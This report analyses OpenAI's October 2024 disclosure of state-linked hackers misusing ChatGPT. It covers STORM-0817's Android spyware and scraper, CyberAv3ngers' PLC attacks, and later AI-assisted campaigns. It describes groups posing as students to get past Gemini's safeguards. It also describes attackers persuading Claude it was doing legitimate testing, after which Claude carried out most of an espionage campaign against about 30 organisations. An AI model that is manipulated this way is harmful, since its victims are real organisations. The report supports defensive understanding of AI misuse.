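The name STORM-0817 follows a pattern that Microsoft uses for activity clusters. Neowin reported that Microsoft used to give a cluster the prefix "DEV-" and a number until it had confirmed who was behind it. In April 2023 Microsoft changed the prefix to "Storm-", so DEV-1084 became Storm-1084. If Microsoft assigns the numbers in order, it was probably already tracking number 0817 by then.

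The group asked ChatGPT to help debug and build spyware for Android phones. OpenAI called the malware "relatively rudimentary", with the standard features of surveillance software. From the code in the prompts, OpenAI concluded that it could collect:

- contacts and call logs
- the phone's location, model and identification number
- a list of installed apps
- browsing history and screenshots
- photos, documents and other files in the phone's external storage
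- downloaded files, including those that arrived through WhatsApp and the messaging app IMO

WhatsApp encrypts files while they travel between phones, but that doesn't protect a copy that another app can read from the phone's storage. OpenAI's list does not include microphone recordings or the text of messages, which more advanced phone spyware can often collect. The data on the list would still show where someone had been and whom they had called.

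The group also wanted help with the C2 server code that would handle connections from infected phones.

### What the pasted code gave away

A user normally has to show ChatGPT code to have it debugged, so OpenAI's investigators could see STORM-0817's unfinished spyware in the group's prompts.

OpenAI identified the two Android packages in which the group was using the phone code, com.example.myttt and com.mihanwebmaster.ashpazi. Android uses package names to tell apps apart. "Com.example" is a common placeholder in Android programming, so the first package may have been a test version. "Ashpazi" is Persian for cooking, and the group may have planned to disguise the second package as a recipe app, although OpenAI did not say so.

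According to the server code, the C2 server ran on a common combination of Windows, the Apache web server, the MySQL database and a scripting language such as PHP. During testing the group used the domain stickhero[.]pro (OpenAI added the brackets to prevent accidental visits). Two of the server files that OpenAI listed are named after call logs and PDF documents, which the spyware was meant to collect.

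CyberAv3ngers revealed less about itself than STORM-0817 did. Its questions showed which products and countries interested it, but OpenAI published no domain, server or malware belonging to the group. OpenAI noted that attackers would once have put many of those questions to a search engine. STORM-0817 gave ChatGPT the source code of unfinished spyware, which a search engine would not normally receive.

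MUDDYCOAST, another Iranian group, exposed itself in a similar way. It posed as a student or researcher to get around the safeguards on Google's Gemini models. SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that in doing so the group revealed the domain of its own C2 server, which helped Google disrupt its activity.

Such information can go out of date quickly. STORM-0817 could register a new domain and rename its apps within a day, and losing its accounts gave it a reason to. A more careful group could remove identifying details from its code before pasting it into ChatGPT, or run a model on its own computers. OpenAI did not report whether any industry partner that received its indicators had found the spyware on a phone.

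### The journalist and the Pakistani cybersecurity staff

STORM-0817 also asked for help with a *scraper*, a program that automatically collects information from web pages. The scraper took an Instagram username and tried to retrieve details of all the account's followers. OpenAI wrote that the group appeared to be testing it on several people, including an Iranian journalist critical of the government. OpenAI did not name the journalist or say whether the tests worked.

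A list of followers can help someone identify a journalist's readers or supporters, and followers inside Iran could be at risk if the authorities obtained it. OpenAI did not say why the group wanted the list. The Washington Times reported that STORM-0817 had tried to use OpenAI's services to collect information on the journalist. OpenAI made the narrower claim that the group used ChatGPT to fix the code of the scraper, which was a separate program.

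Third, the group used ChatGPT to translate into Persian the LinkedIn profiles of people who worked at Pakistan's National Center for Cyber Security. It also asked about the National Cybercrime and Forensics Lab at Air University in Pakistan, which OpenAI said supports the country's air force, navy and police. OpenAI regarded this as a search for information on potential targets. Such profiles can be useful for spear phishing, but OpenAI reported no attempt to contact any of the staff.

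OpenAI did not connect the three activities. The spyware may have been meant for people like the journalist or the Pakistani staff, but OpenAI published nothing that identifies an intended victim. A cooking app with a Persian name would be a more natural lure for Iranians than for Pakistani security specialists.

### No independent analysis of STORM-0817

Web searches for STORM-0817, its test domain and one of its two app names turned up no independent analysis of the group. News stories such as the one in The Washington Times repeat OpenAI's account. Microsoft may know more if it coined the name, and the partners that received OpenAI's indicators may have investigated them privately.

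OpenAI is therefore the only public source for the claims about the group, including that it is based in Iran, that it targeted the journalist and that its malware was rudimentary. OpenAI published neither the malware's code nor a file fingerprint that would let other researchers recognise a copy. They can search for the domain and the package names, but a match would be weak evidence by itself, because anyone can give an Android app the same package name.

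## Did the models give the attackers anything they lacked?

OpenAI said its models gave the attackers little or nothing they lacked. The published evidence fits the narrower claim that the models gave the three groups no new capabilities. It doesn't show how much time the models saved or whether they let less skilled people do the work. By August 2026, US agencies were warning about both effects.

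### Three verdicts in three wordings

OpenAI ended each hacking case with a short assessment of impact. OpenAI did not use the same comparison each time.

| Group | What OpenAI thought the models gave it | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| SweetSpecter | No apparent "novel capabilities or directions" | "multiple publicly available resources" |
| CyberAv3ngers | Nothing novel, and only "limited, incremental capabilities" | Public tools without AI, which could already do the same |
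| STORM-0817 | "limited, incremental capabilities" | What lies "beyond" the reach of public tools without AI |

OpenAI's finding on CyberAv3ngers is odd if taken literally, because a capability that existing tools already provide is not an incremental gain. OpenAI may have meant that its models were a bit more convenient than those tools. It conceded slightly more about STORM-0817, implying that its models gave the group a little help that no other public tool would have. OpenAI called this finding "similar" to the one on SweetSpecter, although it had reported no gain for that group.

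The difference may come from loose drafting, or from what each group asked for. SweetSpecter and CyberAv3ngers asked many questions that have public answers. STORM-0817 wanted help finding the faults in its own unfinished code, which a search engine can't do.

Another weakness of the SweetSpecter comparison is that "publicly available resources" could include other companies' chatbots. If so, the verdict would mean only that OpenAI's models were no more useful than a rival's.

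OpenAI wrote that across all eleven cases it had seen no evidence of "meaningful breakthroughs" in attackers' ability to create "substantially new malware". This is a demanding standard. SugarGh0st, the trojan in the emails to OpenAI's employees, is a working spying tool but might not meet it, because its developers adapted older public code.

OpenAI added that this finding was consistent with its August 2024 evaluation of GPT-4o, which it had released that May. The evaluation included capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver breaks into a practice system to find hidden text. With ten attempts at each, GPT-4o solved 19% of the high-school challenges, none of the university ones and 1% of the professional ones.

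The test showed that GPT-4o was a poor hacker when working by itself, but it is much weaker evidence of how useful the model was to a human hacker who wanted a profile translated or a script repaired. Only five of the 32 requests in OpenAI's tables are labelled "vulnerability research", the category closest to what the test measured. OpenAI also did not say which of its models the three groups used.

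### What the comparison with public tools leaves out

A model can give an attacker an ability that nobody had before, help an attacker work faster, or let a beginner do what used to take an expert. OpenAI's comparison mostly addresses the first of these. Free programs that communicate over Modbus, the industrial protocol CyberAv3ngers asked about, have existed for years. A chatbot that writes one therefore adds nothing by this measure, though it might help someone who can't program.

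OpenAI published very few of the numbers needed to judge whether its models made the attackers faster or more skilled. It gave no count of accounts or prompts in the hacking cases, no refusal rate and no estimate of time saved. The Washington Times noted at the time that the scale and frequency of use were not fully apparent. SweetSpecter's twelve example requests could have come from one afternoon or from months of daily work.

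OpenAI did consider labor elsewhere in the same report. It wrote that threat actors were using AI to try to raise their "efficiency or productivity". In one propaganda case, it found about 150 accounts on X and Facebook belonging to a commenting network it called A2Z, and judged that running them without AI would probably have taken "a large team of trolls". The network still had little impact, since most of its posts got little or no reaction. OpenAI made no similar estimate of the labor AI saved the hackers.

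### The case for OpenAI's reading

Many of the requests were basic. A router's default password is usually in its manual, and the vulnerabilities the groups asked about by CVE number were in a public catalogue.

The known attacks didn't need a capable assistant either. CISA reported that the Unitronics controllers CyberAv3ngers broke into in 2023 were open to the internet with default passwords. Dragos (2026), an industrial security company, associates CyberAv3ngers with a group it calls Bauxite, whose work it summed up as actions against "easy-to-access targets". SweetSpecter already had working malware and a way to deliver it.

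STORM-0817 fits this argument less well. OpenAI considered the group's spyware rudimentary. A group that needs help with rudimentary spyware probably has weak programmers, who gain the most from a tool that fixes code. The group might have copied or bought spyware instead. It is unknown whether it would have finished its own without ChatGPT.

OpenAI was probably right that its models gave the groups no new kind of capability. Its broader suggestion that the help was "limited" is plausible for two of the groups, but outsiders can't check that judgment.

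### CyberAv3ngers after the ban

Of the three groups, CyberAv3ngers has the best-documented later history. In December 2024 the security company Claroty described IOCONTROL, custom malware it linked to the group. The malware runs on routers, cameras, PLCs and other Linux-based devices, and Claroty got its copy from a system that controls fuel pumps. Securonix's *CyberAv3ngers Reprised* reports that the main C2 domain was registered on 23 November 2023, the day after the Unitronics campaign began.

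If that date is right, the group was preparing custom malware almost a year before OpenAI's report, which supports OpenAI's view that the group didn't depend on ChatGPT. It also makes the requests harder to explain, because people who can build IOCONTROL shouldn't need to ask why a short script returns an error. The banned accounts may have belonged to junior members, or to someone else, since the attribution depends on an unnamed source.

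On 7 April 2026, the FBI, CISA and four other US agencies described a larger campaign against American PLCs in *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure*. Since at least March, hackers had been connecting to exposed controllers made by Rockwell Automation. They rented servers abroad and ran the manufacturer's programming software on them, so that the controllers accepted the connection. They then copied the controllers' project files, which hold the program and settings, and falsified what operators saw on their screens. A few victims suffered disruption and financial loss.

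The agencies' 22 July update added Siemens and Schneider Electric controllers and a more dangerous technique. At one American site, the hackers loaded a program that kept the equipment running but overrode the instructions that held it within safe limits. The agencies also found changes that disabled shutdown and alarm functions, so a system could become unsafe without anyone noticing. In 2023 the group had put slogans on screens and replaced controllers' programs with its own malicious code.

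The agencies blamed "Iranian-affiliated" hackers and mentioned CyberAv3ngers only for similar earlier attacks. Unit 42's *The Evolution of CyberAv3ngers Water and Wastewater Systems Targeting* (2026), published on 30 November, attributed a campaign against water and energy organisations in the United States and Britain to CyberAv3ngers. The two accounts almost certainly describe the same activity, because 18 of the 21 server addresses that the agencies published are also among the Unit 42 addresses reproduced in ThreatRoundup's *CyberAv3ngers Built an 18-Month Toolkit to Rewire US Water PLCs* (2026). Unit 42 may have started from the agencies' list, so the overlap doesn't independently confirm who was behind the campaign.

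Unit 42 traced about 18 months of preparation. IntelFusions' *CyberAv3ngers pre-positioned servers to hit water PLCs* (2026) gives the details:

- The group rented more than 65 servers from European providers and had controlled one of them since January 2024.
- On 24 November 2025, nine servers sent 4,423 probes to 16 organisations, spread out so as not to trigger alerts.
- Between March and June 2026, a workstation in Switzerland gained tools for a new industrial system roughly every month.

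The group used no custom malware in this campaign, and Siemens found no previously unknown flaws in its products. ThreatRoundup noted that Unit 42 did not report that any water became unsafe.

### Did anyone find AI in these attacks?

The agencies did not mention AI in their technical account of the Iranian campaign in either April or July, and neither did IntelFusions in its summary of Unit 42's study. The campaign as they describe it needed patience, rented servers and commercial software, all of which were available without a chatbot.

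However, this is weak evidence that the hackers worked without AI. Investigators saw servers, network traffic and altered controller programs, which would not show whether someone had asked a model how a Rockwell program works before rewriting it.

Another security firm, Recorded Future, did find AI use. In November 2026 it reported that the group had moved AI from personal chatbot accounts into the group's own attack infrastructure, according to IntelFusions' *Iranian OT hackers add AI to their attack workflow* (2026). Recorded Future calls the group GreenJuliett and treats it as the same as CyberAv3ngers. IntelFusions described the new setup as an "in-house AI gateway", which usually means software that passes requests to one or more models. Sabin's *Iran's hackers are gearing up for AI-powered disruption* (2026) also reported evidence that Iranian hackers were using AI for attacks on critical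 infrastructure, though that evidence may come from the same research.

If OpenAI identified the accounts correctly, its ban did not end the group's use of AI. Hackers who go to the trouble of running AI on their own servers presumably find it useful, but the finding doesn't show how much faster or better it makes them.

Recorded Future also saw servers linked to the group scanning or trying to exploit firewalls in six Middle Eastern countries between August and October 2026. One was Jordan, and the ChatGPT users had asked about industrial routers and electricity companies there. The match is loose because this activity came two years after the questions, but it is consistent with OpenAI's suspicion that the questions were about targets.

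The attribution of two other incidents is less certain. On 11 and 12 October 2026, someone changed the defrost settings of refrigeration controllers at more than 700 French shops, causing fires and spoiling food. France blamed Shahid Kaveh, a unit of the Revolutionary Guard's cyber command. In a December 2026 article, The Hacker News treated Shahid Kaveh as another name for CyberAv3ngers, but Recorded Future had not independently tied GreenJuliett's servers to the attack. The July 2026 attacks on more than 30 water systems in Minnesota are still only provisionally attributed, so they are poor evidence of what CyberAv3ngers can now do.

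### AI-written scripts for Siemens controllers

In August 2026, US agencies gave a very different assessment of how much AI helps attackers. The NSA, CISA, the FBI and two other agencies warned in *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026) that hackers were using AI to write scripts for attacking a widely used family of controllers. They said AI was "dramatically reducing the technical expertise and time required" to develop such tools. Jones (2026) reported the warning on 19 August in *AI-backed campaign targeting vulnerable Siemens S7 devices, CISA and FBI warn*.

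The hackers used internet scanning services to look for exposed controllers. Their scripts, which they disguised as ordinary monitoring tools, used a free software library that can read and change a Siemens controller's memory and program. The agencies thought the hackers were mainly exploring targets and refining their methods to prepare for later disruption. The agencies described damage that could follow but did not report any.

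These scripts would hardly count as uplift by the standard OpenAI applied in 2024. The library was free, the flaws were already known and some of the controllers had default passwords. A competent engineer could have written the scripts without AI. The agencies were worried because less skilled people could now have them too, and quickly. That is a different test, and a more relevant one for a water utility with an exposed controller, because the number of people able to attack it matters as much as the novelty of their tools.

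The agencies gave no figure for the time saved and did not explain how they knew AI had written the scripts.

They also did not identify the hackers, who could be the Iranians from the July update, who had targeted some of the same Siemens models, or a different group. The July update describes people using Siemens's own engineering software, while the August advisory describes custom scripts, but one group could do both.

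### From "limited help" to models that run attacks

OpenAI still held its 2024 assessment a year later, writing in October 2025 that threat actors were adding AI to old methods to move faster and were not gaining novel offensive capabilities from its models. It did, however, state the gain in speed more plainly than it had in the 2024 hacking cases.

The 2024 assessment relied on GPT-4o's exam results, which soon went out of date and are very weak evidence of what attackers could do with its successors. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability under its safety framework. OpenAI said it had no definitive proof that the model could automate an attack from start to finish, and was classifying it that way as a precaution.

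By the second half of 2026, OpenAI's public tone had changed. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Exec Tells People to Expect Routine AI-Driven Cyberattacks* (2026) reported this warning from Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer. In October, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* described a limited time to strengthen defenses before advanced offensive capabilities become widely available. These are policy statements and contain no new evidence about particular hackers. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations*, a threat report from the same month, covers two propaganda operations and no hacking group.

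Google's reports changed in a similar way. In January 2025, its threat-intelligence team wrote that its Gemini models were making hackers more productive but that the hackers had not yet developed novel capabilities. That November, the team described malware that queries a language model while running. One example, from the Russian military group APT28, prompted a model to write the commands for collecting files from a victim's computer. Older malware would have had those commands built in.

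Anthropic published the clearest evidence on whether models give attackers skills they lack. In August 2025 it reported on a criminal who sold ransomware, malware that locks a victim's files until they pay. He appeared unable to build its core parts without Claude. The ransomware was ordinary, and other criminals could have written it themselves, so comparing it with public tools would not have shown that he seemed to need Claude to make it.

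In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude to target about 30 organisations and got into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the hands-on work, with people stepping in at a few decision points. The attackers had persuaded Claude that it was doing legitimate security testing. Claude also made mistakes, and sometimes reported passwords that did not work.

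The tools in that campaign were mostly standard open-source programs, so OpenAI's 2024 sentence about "publicly available, non-AI powered tools" would have been largely correct there too. But it would have left out that a handful of people had targeted some 30 organisations with a model doing most of the work. In the October 2024 cases, every request OpenAI published came from a person who still had to carry out the attack.
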